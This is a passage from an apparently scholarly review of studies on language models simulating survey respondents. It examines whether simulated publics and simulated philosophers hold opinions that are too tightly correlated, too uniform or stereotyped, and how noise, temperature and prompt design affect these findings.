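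Matching the results separately within each party goes further, since it corrects the gap between Democrats and Republicans by construction. It still left the cross-issue correlation at 1.1 to 1.3 times the human value for Qwen and 1.5 to 2.0 times for Gemma, probably because the prompts specify ideology and strength of partisanship as well as party. A simulated strong Republican who is conservative will therefore tend to be to the right of a simulated moderate who only leans Republican across issues. The adjustment treats both as members of the same group and preserves their order on every question.

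Qwen's ratios are comparatively low partly because its simulated people's answers were noisy. After this adjustment, their test-retest reliability was only a little over half that of real respondents. Noise weakens correlations, so if the simulated people held their opinions more steadily, their correlations would be further from the human pattern.

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the converse test by building a public with correct toplines and no other structure. They used an online personality survey and filled in each item by sampling from the real distribution of answers to that item alone. This public reproduced the toplines closely, but its correlations between personality traits were off by an average of 0.17. A second statistical method, which also copied the relationships between items, reduced the average error to 0.04 and matched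 the toplines about as well. The researchers work at Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, though most of their findings are unflattering to the technology.

### Too consistent in which sense?

In the same benchmark study, Chidichimo and colleagues compared nine language models with people and concluded that the models often answer "too consistently". The phrase mostly refers to the stability of individual answers rather than to excess constraint. They measured whether a simulated person gives the same answer to the same question twice, and whether rewording a question changes the answer.

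Real people who met the same personality item twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models gave the same answer more often than that, and Gemma did so 99% of the time. When the researchers reworded questions about values without changing their meaning, real people's answers matched across versions about 85% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached about 90%, and the other eight models gave the same answer every time.

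These tests measure stability rather than ideology. Qwen repeated its answers only 54% of the time, well below the human rate, yet it produced excess cross-issue correlation in all three of Bang and colleagues' surveys. GPT-6.1-Sol's simulated people were both far too ideological and too stable, with test-retest reliability 1.38 times that of real people. A model's stability therefore doesn't show whether its opinions are too tightly connected.

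A model may also give repeatable answers that don't fit together well. Some personality questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, and real people endorsed or rejected both about 8% of the time. Scout did this about 21% of the time, although it repeated its answers more often than people did. Such answers can be compatible, since someone may be outgoing at work and shy at parties, but Scout's high rate suggests that repeating an answer and maintaining a coherent personality are different abilities.

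In another test, real and simulated respondents said how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed on it. About 48% of the real respondents lowered their belief at least once as the agreement rose, while none of the simulated respondents did.

Only one part of the benchmark comes close to measuring constraint in the sense used here. In a US Census Bureau survey about household life, people's answers to questions about the same underlying matter correlated more strongly than their answers to questions about different matters, by about 0.20. For the four models that gave usable estimates, the difference was between −0.09 and 0.07, so their answers barely reflected which questions were related. This fits with the missing secondary dimensions that Barrie and Cerina found, but it is ambiguous evidence of excess constraint, because the difference shrinks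 if answers to unrelated questions correlate too strongly or if answers to related questions correlate too weakly.

### Does the pattern depend on American parties?

Barrie and Cerina, Bang and colleagues, and Shor and colleagues all studied the United States, where the two parties take opposing sides on nearly every issue. American political writing often describes what Democrats and Republicans think, and most of these studies told the model which party the respondent supported. The excess consistency might therefore be specific to American partisanship.

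The best evidence against excess consistency comes from *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). Suchecki and Florès took 500 European Social Survey respondents from each of 28 countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as personas based on them. The questions covered subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change, religion and obedience. Each persona gave one respondent's country, nine facts about their life, and their 21 ratings of personal values, such as the importance of tradition or equal treatment. The prompts mentioned neither party nor ideology, and the models answered each question in a separate call.

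Suchecki and Florès summarized the correlations with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions the answers effectively have. It would be 15 if no two questions correlated and 1 if all of them moved together. The real respondents scored 9.67, Gemini's personas 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's 5.31. For 15 questions, the definition works out to

participation ratio = 15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation)

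so we can turn the scores back into correlations. The typical correlation, meaning the square root of the average squared one, was about 0.20 among real respondents, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated answers were thus nearly twice as correlated as the real ones, which is close to the lower results in Bang and colleagues' surveys. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 15 questions include some closely related ones, such as three about trusting other people. But an excess of this size appeared without any party label at all.

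The 31 traits in the descriptions also explained far more of the variation in simulated answers (70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini) than in real people's answers (19%). Even so, the simulated answers correlated with those of the matched real person at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while an ordinary regression on the same traits, fitted to real answers, reached 0.44.

Traits explain less of the variation in real people's survey answers than in GPT-5-mini's, and noise in the human answers could account for some of that gap but not most of it. Suchecki and Florès calculated that if half of the variation in human answers were noise, the traits would explain 38% of what remained, compared with 88% for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. To close the gap on a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the human variation. Lauderdale and colleagues'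 estimate for Americans' policy opinions was 45%.

In the European data, simulated people can also vary too much. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between personas alone produced about 1.2 times the total variation in the real answers. Simulated people described as valuing rules gave answers much too far from those of people described as not valuing them. The exaggerated gap between American parties may be one case of a broader tendency to overstate the differences between kinds of people.

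The simulated public also included far fewer people with little interest in politics. Among the real Europeans, 20% said that they were not at all interested, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. The share who were either hardly or not at all interested was 55% among the real Europeans, 5% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-5-mini. The prompts didn't state anyone's interest in politics, so these shares reflect the models' defaults. Since loosely connected opinions are most common among people who pay little attention to politics, a simulated public with so few of them would be too consistent even if it represented engaged people perfectly.

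Some evidence suggests the same tendency outside political attitudes. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, simulated participants in three online surveys about misinformation. The simulations exaggerated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. Statistical models also explained much more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones. The models fitted to simulated answers gave heavy weight to people's attitudes and very little to their social networks, even though the profiles used in the simulations described both.

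These results don't show how large the excess is outside the United States. Suchecki and Florès pooled all 28 countries, so some of the variety among real respondents comes from differences between countries, although country explained only about 6% of the variation in human answers. They wrote every prompt in English and introduced each persona as a consumer, and both models they used are well behind the current frontier. Giving models the party loyalties of voters in a multi-party system, such as the Netherlands, would test more directly whether the American results generalize.

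The American figures may also depend on how researchers write the prompt. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders, and estimated support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 percentage points depending on the order. They examined overall support rather than correlations, so it isn't clear how much the order would affect measures of constraint.

The evidence also doesn't show what kind of person's beliefs the models distort most. None of the three surveys that Bang and colleagues used measured interest in politics directly. The study's ratios compare whole publics, so they can't show whether the models make everyone somewhat too ideological or mainly portray inattentive people as committed partisans.

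## Does the same happen when models simulate experts?

Experts are a harder test because their views might really be highly consistent. The congressional candidates Converse studied had much more closely connected opinions than voters did, and philosophers are trained to look for contradictions in one another's views and their own. If models err mainly by portraying inattentive people as engaged, the excess consistency should shrink when they simulate experts answering questions about their own field.

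### How consistent are philosophers?

The largest source on what philosophers believe is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, whose results Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. Each answered at least 50 of 100 questions, on subjects including God, free will, vagueness and eating meat.

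Some answers correlate strongly. Philosophers who believe in God tend to reject physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical (−0.52), and tend not to think abortion is permissible (−0.65). Other strong correlations are almost a matter of logic, such as accepting dualism about consciousness and rejecting physicalism. But Bourget and Chalmers found no large clusters of closely related views, and no single answer explained more than 3.5% of the variation in all the others.

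Philosophers' views also don't fall on one dimension, even though philosophers have reflected on them at length. The first component, which runs roughly from moral realism and rationalism to their opposites, accounted for 12.3% of the variation. The second, which may reflect how friendly a philosopher is to science, accounted for 8.8%, and four more accounted for at least 2% each. With 101 variables, the first component would account for 12.3% if every pair of answers correlated at about 0.11.

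That figure partly reflects the survey's breadth. There is little reason to expect a philosopher's view of vagueness to predict whether she eats meat. The previous survey had only 30 questions, and *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) puts more emphasis on the structure in its results, concluding that a few underlying components, rather than just one, predict much of the variation in philosophers' views.

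The order of the questions can affect experts' answers too. The 2020 survey asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man, 84% would divert the trolley when asked about that first, but only 67% would when asked about the footbridge first. Some of them apparently felt bound to refuse to divert the trolley because they had just refused to kill one person to save five. Bourget and Chalmers found few order effects this strong.

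### 277 simulated philosophers

*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested whether language models reproduce this variety. The researchers collected the online profiles of 277 professional philosophers and any answers they had made public to the 100 survey questions. Each persona prompt gave a philosopher's university, doctorate, areas of specialization and other interests, but none of their opinions. The researchers coded answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", with "agnostic" at 0.5.

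They tested six language models, plus a version of one, Llama, that they had trained further on real philosophers' answers. The table's last column gives the strongest correlation between any profile detail, usually a specialization, and any philosophical position.

| Respondents | Variance per question | Share of variation in the top six components | Strongest link between a profile detail and a position |
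|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers (the 277) | 0.062 | 22.4% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 28.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 28.0% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 31.7% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 30.0% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 33.5% | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 29.1% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 29.5% | 0.66 |

Real philosophers' answers to a typical question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as those of simulated philosophers. The ratio is 1.8 to 3.6 on Shi and Haupt's project website, which uses a different rule for choosing which answer option to analyze. On ten questions, all of Claude's simulated philosophers gave the same answer.

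Low variance is a different problem from high constraint. If every simulated philosopher accepts a view, their answers on it can't correlate with anything, so a population could be far too uniform and still show no constraint. The evidence about constraint comes from the component shares, which suggest that the remaining differences between simulated philosophers lie along fewer dimensions than the differences between real ones.

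These dimensions also seem to be the wrong ones. Shi and Haupt measured the correlation between real philosophers' answers to each pair of questions and compared it with the correlation for the same pair in each simulation. If a model put strong and weak connections in the right places, the two lists would match closely. The match was between 0.02 and 0.16, depending on the model and on which of two versions of the calculation they used.

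### Specialists as stereotypes

The models' clearest errors concern what specialists believe. In the large human survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were somewhat more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason, which ties good reasoning about action to virtue and living well (correlation 0.26). Among the 277 philosophers, specialists accepted the view only 1.9 percentage points more often than others, while in the simulations the difference averaged 68.9 points.

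A stranger case involves the biological view of personal identity, which holds that a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. In four of the models, simulated philosophers of biology were about 43 points more likely on average to hold this view, and in GPT-5.1 the correlation was 0.93. The large survey found no significant difference between real philosophers of biology and everyone else. The models seem to have matched the words "biology" and "biological". Philosophers of biology study questions such as whether natural selection acts on genes or organisms, which have little to do with what makes someone the same person over time.

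The models similarly linked specializing in logic with accepting logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. The correlation was 0.89 in GPT-5.1 and 0.82 in Claude. In the human survey, philosophers of mathematics, who presumably know the view best, were slightly less likely than others to accept it.

Even when a stereotype is true, the models exaggerate it. About 78% of real specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Shi and Haupt count this as a case GPT-5.1 got right, because the model also linked the specialization to theism. But the correlation was 0.88 in the simulation and only 0.40 in the large survey. With a correlation as high as 0.88, few of the simulated philosophers can be atheists who specialize in religion or theists who work on something else.

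Shi and Haupt understate the strongest human link between a specialization and a position. They give it as 0.29, which would make GPT-5.1's maximum more than three times as high, but the tables that Bourget and Chalmers published include a correlation of 0.48, between specializing in the philosophy of religion and believing that a designer explains why the universe's physical constants suit life. The gap is therefore smaller, though every model's strongest link is still well above 0.48.

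The typical link wasn't exaggerated, however. Across about 9,000 combinations of profile details and positions, the average size of the correlation was 0.10 among the real philosophers and 0.08 or 0.09 in the simulations. The human average is probably inflated by chance, because many of the human answers are missing. Still, the models seem to exaggerate some links enormously, often where a specialization and a position have similar names, and leave most others weak.

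### How much can 19% of the answers show?

The 277 real philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered, which makes the evidence about dimensions much weaker than the evidence about stereotypes. If each of them answered 19 questions, then on average only about ten people answered both questions in any given pair. (The overlap would be larger if a few enthusiasts answered nearly everything, but then the correlations would mostly describe the enthusiasts.)

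A correlation calculated from ten people can easily be wrong by 0.3. Suppose the true correlations between questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, and sampling error adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.33. Only 17% of the variance in the measured correlations would then be real, so even a perfect simulation's correlations would correlate with them at only √0.17, or about 0.41. The best model's 0.16 is still poor compared with 0.41, but less so than compared with 1.

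The human share of 22.4% is also uncertain. In the full survey, the first six components account for 36.2% of the variation, more than in any of the simulations (28% to 34%). Bourget and Chalmers filled in missing answers with statistical estimates, which tends to make opinions look more tightly connected, while Shi and Haupt used only the answers philosophers gave. So it isn't clear that simulated philosophers' views vary along fewer dimensions than real philosophers' do.

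The small sample's leading dimension doesn't closely resemble the full survey's either. It depends most on opinions about true contradictions, philosophical progress and possible worlds, and shows no sign of moral realism, which is prominent in the full survey. Claude's leading dimension combines views on consciousness with views on which argument for God's existence is strongest. Shi and Haupt interpret this as Claude grouping questions by surface topic. But real philosophers who accept dualism about consciousness are more likely to believe in God, with a correlation of 0.43 in the full survey, so Claude may have picked up a real pattern that the smaller sample was too sparse to show.

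Fewer than five specialists in the sample had answered for the Aristotelian and biological stereotypes, so the sample alone can't rule out a real difference. The large survey is better evidence, and it supports the main claim about both.

Another problem is that Shi and Haupt set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. The model then always gives its most probable answer. Suppose 70% of metaphysicians and 40% of other philosophers accept some view, and the model's probabilities match those figures. At temperature zero, every simulated metaphysician will accept the view and every other simulated philosopher will reject it. If the figures are instead 70% and 60%, all of them will accept it, and the variance will be zero. A model with accurate probabilities could therefore produce both the uniformity and the stereotypes.

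Temperature probably doesn't explain all of the errors. Only 19% of philosophers in the large survey accept or lean toward the biological view of personal identity, compared with 44% for the psychological view. A model has to greatly overestimate the biological view's popularity among philosophers of biology to make it their most probable answer. But these results don't show how much of the lost variety would return if the researchers drew answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as Bang and colleagues did with the American public.

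### Training on real philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt trained Llama further with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred of two answers to the same prompt more probable relative to the other. They built 3,434 such pairs from the survey responses of 226 philosophers. The preferred answer was the philosopher's own, and the rejected answer reversed it, so that "accept" became "reject" and "lean toward" became "lean against".

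Training brought the simulation's mix of strong, weak and negative correlations closer to that found among real philosophers, reducing the divergence between the two distributions by 60%. But this measure ignores which questions are correlated. The match for particular pairs of questions rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, so the trained model's connections were still mostly between the wrong questions.

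The variance per question also fell by a third, and on 15 questions, including whether conscious states are identical to brain states, every simulated philosopher now gave the same answer. But answers became much more varied on some questions, such as whether there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too little training data and a training method that pushes the model toward one "correct" position on each question. For example, if four in five philosophers in the training data accept a view, four in five of the training pairs on that view reward the model for accepting it, and a small model may learn to accept it for every philosopher it simulates. The experiment used only one model, one training method and one set of settings, so it can't show which explanation is right.

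### Are electrons real?

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, studied the debate between scientific realists and instrumentalists instead of the whole of philosophy. Realists believe that successful science describes the world as it is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for making predictions. In an earlier survey by Henne and colleagues, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated their agreement with 30 statements about this debate, such as "Electrons exist", on a scale from 0 to 100.

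The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo play each of the 535 people and rate all 30 statements in a single reply. The prompts for physicists described their field, experience and type of research. The prompts for philosophers included each philosopher's self-identified position in the debate, such as structural realism, which nearly gave the model the answers. The simulated averages were fairly accurate, with a typical error of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

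To measure coherence, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used the 14 statements that favor realism and the 8 that oppose it. With the ratings of the opposing statements reversed, so that a high number always means realism, a committed realist would give high numbers throughout and a committed instrumentalist low ones. The standard deviation of one person's 22 numbers, σ, shows how far that person departs from a uniform position. The largest possible value is 50, so

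coherence score = 50 − average σ

Simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher on coherence than real physicists, and simulated philosophers scored 5.0 points higher than real philosophers. Real philosophers were more coherent than real physicists by 3.6 points, but the simulated groups differed by only 0.9 points.

But a high score doesn't require a coherent position, since someone who answers 50 to everything gets the maximum. Answering at random, with every number equally likely, gives a σ of about 29 and so a score of about 21, not 0.

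A simulated person can also get a high coherence score just by giving average answers. Suppose one physicist rates two realist statements at 100 and 20, and another rates them at 20 and 100. Each has a σ of 40 and a coherence score of 10. A simulated physicist who gives the average of their answers will rate both statements at 60 and score 50, although neither real physicist gave those ratings.

Something like this probably happened in the study. Real respondents' answers to a statement usually spread across the scale or piled up at one end, while the simulated answers clustered around the average. The standard deviation across simulated respondents was lower by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. Some of the apparent coherence may therefore come from the loss of individual differences rather than from a firmer commitment to realism or instrumentalism.

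The score also penalizes some carefully reasoned positions. Entity realists believe in things that experimenters can manipulate, such as electrons, but doubt the theories that describe them. An entity realist would agree strongly that electrons exist but disagree that our best physical theories are at least approximately true. Both statements count as realist, so she would score as less coherent than someone who agreed with both out of habit. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest, provocatively, that machines may be better philosophers than humans if coherence measures a position's strength. This kind of coherence doesn't support that conclusion, because the score compares people's answers with two ready-made positions and ignores their reasons.

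The researchers chose GPT-3.5-turbo because it came out before the survey's results, so it couldn't have memorized them. They repeated the simulation of physicists with GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano and found almost the same errors in the average answers, of 8.6 and 8.5 points. They reported no coherence scores for these models, so the finding about coherence comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo.

### One debate and a hundred questions

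One study's coherence score describes each person's answers separately, while the other's component share describes how people differ from one another. If every simulated physicist gave the same firmly realist answers, the coherence score would be nearly perfect, but there would be no differences for components to summarize. So the higher coherence scores are not evidence that opinions correlate too strongly across the population.

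Pizzochero and Dellaferrera support a narrower claim, that within one debate, people simulated by an old model departed from the standard positions less often than real experts do. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Shi and Haupt make a good case that models exaggerate what specialists have in common, much as they exaggerate the gap between American parties. They give weaker evidence that models link the wrong views together when simulating philosophers, and their case that these simulated views vary along too few dimensions depends on how missing answers are treated.

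Both studies found too little disagreement on individual questions. That result doesn't depend on correlations calculated from a few people, and it appeared at temperature zero in one study and with a much older model in the other. This finding is the best reason to doubt that a panel of simulated experts would show how much real experts disagree.

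## Could the gap be an artefact, and which results disagree?

Every comparison so far has treated human survey answers as the standard, but those answers contain errors that simulated answers may lack. Part of the gap could therefore come from how surveys measure people rather than how models simulate them. Some studies also seem to contradict the finding, including several in which language models predicted quite accurately which opinions go together.

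### How much of the gap could noise explain?

Random error in survey answers weakens the correlations between them, which is one reason political scientists have argued for decades about how closely people's opinions are connected. Suppose two opinions truly correlate at 0.30 and each survey question has a reliability of 0.6. When the reliabilities are equal, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the reliability, so the survey answers would correlate at 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.18. If a simulator reproduced everyone's opinions perfectly and added no noise, its answers would correlate at 0.30. They would be 1.67 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers, even though the underlying opinions were the same.

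Some of the measured ratios are about this size, such as 1.58 and 1.73 for Qwen. But simulated people can be noisy too, so a fair comparison has to allow for noise on both sides:

observed ratio = true ratio × (reliability of simulated answers / reliability of human answers)

Bang and colleagues measured both reliabilities. After they matched the results for each question within each party, Qwen's simulated people were only 0.52 times as reliable as real people in the first survey. That much noise should have made them look less ideological than real people, but their cross-issue correlation was 1.21 times the human value. The formula gives a corrected ratio of 1.21/0.52, or about 2.3.

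The researchers also removed the noise directly by "sharpening" the model's probabilities, which means raising each one to the same power and rescaling them so they add up to 1. With a power of 20, a simulated person who had a 60% chance of supporting a policy supports it almost every time. The table shows the cross-issue correlation relative to real respondents, with relative reliability in brackets.

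| Survey | Qwen | Qwen, sharpened | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions, online workers | 1.21 (0.52) | 1.66 (0.94) | 2.03 (0.98) |
| General Social Survey | 1.33 (0.58) | 1.46 (0.92) | 1.55 (0.97) |
| Federal spending | 1.13 (0.56) | 1.63 (0.94) | 1.45 (1.02) |

Gemma is the clearest evidence against the noise argument. Without any sharpening, its simulated people were about as reliable as real ones, so noise affects both groups about equally, yet their opinions were still 1.45 to 2.03 times as correlated as real people's. Sharpened Qwen is slightly weaker evidence, because sharpening also turns simulated people who only lean toward an answer into firm supporters of it. Its ratio of 1.66 is below the 2.3 the formula predicts, probably in part because the formula also scales up correlations that arise by chance in a small sample.

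The human benchmark for the General Social Survey comes from people interviewed two years apart, some of whom had really changed their minds. Simulated people who match that benchmark are noisier than real ones, so the true excess for this survey is probably larger than the table shows.

But a retest can't detect every kind of error. Someone who misunderstands a question the same way twice will give the same answer both times, and someone who remembers a careless first answer may repeat it. Such errors weaken the correlations between issues without lowering the measured reliability. They would have to be very large to explain the results, though. For Gemma's 2.03 to be an artefact, about half of the stable variation in people's answers would have to come from such errors.

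GPT-6.1-Sol's simulated people were 1.38 times as reliable as real ones, so noise inflates its ratio of 4.65. Dividing 4.65 by 1.38 still leaves a ratio of about 3.4.

Noise also can't explain the partly missing dimensions that Barrie and Cerina found. In the earlier example with five economic and five moral questions, the first two dimensions accounted for 31% and 21% of the variation among real people. If those answers have a reliability of 0.6, removing the noise raises every correlation by two thirds, and the shares rise to 45% and 28%. A simulator that was accurate except for lacking noise would therefore have a stronger second dimension than the human data.

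Noise in people's answers could be a larger problem for the European evidence. Suchecki and Florès's results imply typical correlations of about 0.20 among real people and 0.38 among Gemini's personas. If Gemini's answers contained no noise, a reliability of 0.53 in people's answers would produce that gap. Lauderdale and colleagues' estimates imply a reliability of 0.55 for Americans' policy opinions, so noise might account for most of the excess correlation in Europe. It would not account for most of the gap between real people and personas in how well traits predicted answers.

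### Requests, settings and the choice of questions

Some of the excess depends on how many answers a model writes in one reply. Language models generate text in order, so earlier text in a reply can affect later text. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) tested this on 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey. Qwen and Meta's Llama 3.3 gave nineteen answers for each person, on subjects such as trust, politics and well-being, and each request covered either one person or ten.

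Among real people in the same country, the average size of the correlations was 0.19. With one simulated person per request, it was 0.36 for both models. With ten, it rose to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama. Grouping people together therefore made the exaggeration much worse, but the simulated answers were almost twice as correlated as the real ones even without it. (This comparison doesn't correct for noise in the human answers, so the point about the European evidence applies here too.)

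A second experiment showed how strongly earlier answers can affect later ones. Robinson gave the models nine people's answers about body mass and time spent sitting, and had them generate a tenth person's. In one version, the heavier people sat more. Another version kept the same profiles and the same overall distribution of each answer, but paired the answers differently so that the heavier people sat less. Over many repetitions, the correlation between body mass and sitting time among Qwen's generated people was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second.

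These experiments changed what the model had read about other people. A simulated person's own earlier answers might have a similar effect, which could partly explain GPT-6.1-Sol's extreme results. But answering several questions in one reply can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen, Gemma and both of Suchecki and Florès's models answered each question separately.

A temperature of zero can also exaggerate differences between groups, as it may have done with the simulated philosophers, but Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by using random draws. Higher temperatures lower the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person's answers more random.

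Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices matter in combination by producing 252 versions of a simulated sample of 85 people. The versions varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal detail, and whether the questions went into one prompt or several. They differed substantially in how well they recovered the correlation between two psychological scales. Those that did well on one test of accuracy often did badly on another, so a researcher can't rely on one configuration for every purpose. The human correlation used as the benchmark is itself uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, because it comes from only 85 people.

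Missing answers are more likely to hide the gap than to create it. Keeping only people who answered every question probably excludes many who have little interest in politics, whose opinions are the most loosely connected. Replacing each missing answer with a single best estimate tends to strengthen the connections between opinions, as it may have done in the survey of philosophers. Both methods make the human benchmark look more consistent than the public really is. Barrie and Cerina's multiple imputation should reduce this problem.

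The choice of questions strongly affects the ratio. If real answers to two questions correlate at 0.10 and simulated answers at 0.40, the ratio is 4. For a pair that correlates at 0.50 among real people, the ratio cannot exceed 2. A survey about unrelated topics will therefore tend to produce a higher ratio than one about a few partisan controversies. But selective choice of questions is unlikely to explain the excess itself, which appeared across Barrie and Cerina's 52 questions and in three quite different surveys in Bang and colleagues' study.

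### Knowing which opinions go together

Much of the favorable evidence about simulated respondents doesn't concern the connections between opinions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes two common kinds of evaluation, both of which score one question at a time. One checks whether a simulated person gives the same answer as the matching real person, and the other compares the overall percentages giving each answer.

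Other studies do examine connections, but they ask the model to predict them rather than to simulate a whole population. Height is a simple example of the difference. Someone may know that tall parents tend to have tall children and that the correlation is about 0.5. But if they make a best guess of each child's height from the parent's, the guesses will all lie on a straight line, and their correlation with the parents' heights will be 1. Each guess is sensible, but a population made from them would contain no short children of tall parents.

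Ma and Powell found this combination of good knowledge and extreme correlations in GPT-4o. They gave the model a person's answer to one statement and asked how the same person would answer another. For example, they asked how someone who strongly agrees that the government should prioritize climate change would respond to the statement that more guns are bad for society. They repeated this for every pairing of their 64 statements and every possible answer, which took 20,160 prompts.

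The correlations in GPT-4o's predictions closely followed the human ones, correlating with them at 0.80 across the 2,016 pairs. The figure was still 0.77 for pairs with dissimilar wording, so the model's success didn't depend on matching similar words. But the predicted correlations clustered near −1 and 1, whereas most human correlations were moderate.

Those extreme values are weaker evidence of excess consistency than they look. Suppose a model is given each of the five answers in turn, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and predicts "neither agree nor disagree" for the first three and "somewhat agree" for the last two. The correlation between the given and predicted answers is 0.87, even though the prediction changed by only one step. Because Ma and Powell recorded a single best guess for each prompt, at a temperature close to zero, even a model with accurate knowledge of human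 attitudes would have produced correlations that were too strong.

A model can also predict how people's answers correlate without simulating anyone. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan trained a model on more than 74,000 pairs of questionnaire items with known human correlations. The model represents each item as a point in space, and the positions of two items indicate how strongly people's answers to them correlate. On new items, its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.59, with an average error of 0.17. For whole scales, which combine several items, the correlation was 0.84. Other researchers had earlier reached only 0.22 for single items, using a general-purpose model without such training.

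These results are compatible with simulated publics being too consistent. When a model answers a survey as one person after another, nothing checks whether the answers have the right correlations across people. In the two-party example, a model might correctly state that two opinions correlate at 0.16, but if it answers each question as a typical party member would, the simulated public could still show a correlation of 0.81. Bang and colleagues cite similar evidence about single questions from Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), who found that models describe the distribution of a group's opinions better than they simulate it.

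The best-known early result disagrees only partly. *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle and colleagues, popularized "silicon samples" and used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to an American election survey. Associations between pairs of eleven variables were closely similar in the simulated and human data. However, each simulated association paired one generated answer with the real person's answers to other questions, so the test never compared two generated answers from the same simulated person.

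Correlating a simulated answer with a real one makes exaggeration harder to detect. In the two-party example, the correlation is 0.16 between two real answers and 0.81 between two simulated ones, about five times as high. Between a real answer and a simulated one, it is the product of the two party gaps, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is only a little more than twice the real correlation.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the result also depended on the setup. When Cummins repeated the test with 66 combinations of models and settings, the match between simulated and human associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Even 0.84 isn't evidence against excess consistency, because the match measures whether the simulated associations are relatively strong or weak where the human ones are. It would be 1 if every simulated association were exactly twice as strong as the human one.

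### Do simulated publics connect the right opinions?

The evidence conflicts on the separate question of whether models connect the right opinions when they play respondents. In Robinson's European data, the ranking of simulated correlations closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 for both models, even with ten people per request. When all the simulated correlations were too strong, multiplying them by one well-chosen number reduced the average error from 0.28 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama to about 0.10. That is still about half the average human correlation, so scaling every correlation by the same factor doesn't recover the full pattern.

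Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a much poorer match. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, answering questions from the World Values Survey. They gave persona prompts to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and also tested versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit forums for each group. The trained versions came closer to the real toplines, but their correlations matched the human pattern at only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the persona prompts and 0.999 between two random halves of the real data.

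These correlations compare groups, so they don't measure constraint among individuals. Williams and colleagues averaged the answers within each group, then tested whether groups with a high average on one question also had a high average on another. Averaging hides the variety within groups and tends to produce very strong correlations. We can estimate their strength from a check in which the researchers shuffled the real averages at random, which gave a typical error of 0.849. Correlations between ten randomly shuffled averages have a typical size of 1/3, so the real ones must have had a typical size of √(0.849² − 1/9), or about 0.78, far higher than most correlations between individuals' opinions.

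The study also doesn't show whether the simulated groups were too consistent, only that both methods connected the wrong questions. The typical error was 0.68 for the persona prompts and 0.64 for the trained versions, but this measure squares each difference, so a correlation that is too strong counts the same as one that is too weak by the same amount.

Much of the failure may be due to Phi-3 being a weak model. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted its average answers by about a fifth of the scale, so the researchers used both orders to limit the problem. Robinson's models were larger, but they also had an easier task, because their prompts included three other people's real answers and some of the questions were closely related, such as trust in parliament and trust in the courts. Shi and Haupt's larger models matched philosophers poorly, but the human data had too many gaps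 to give a precise benchmark. It is therefore uncertain how well current models connect opinions on unrelated topics.

### Digital twins and news headlines

"Digital twins" are simulated respondents built from detailed information about particular people, often including their earlier survey answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reported weakened "item-level correlations". The term refers to the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question, so this result does not contradict excess consistency. In tests of judgment and decision-making based on data from 2,058 Americans, most of these correlations were below 0.30.

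A simulator can match individuals poorly and still connect their opinions too tightly. Suchecki and Florès found both problems in one European simulation. Zhang and Ma's study also provides some evidence of excess, in the part that examined connections between questions. For more than half of the questions on a 44-question personality test, the strength of the connection to other questions about the same trait differed significantly between people and twins, and it was often greater among the twins. On a second personality test, fewer than half of the questions differed. Since these questions are meant to measure the same trait, the result is only weak evidence about ideology.

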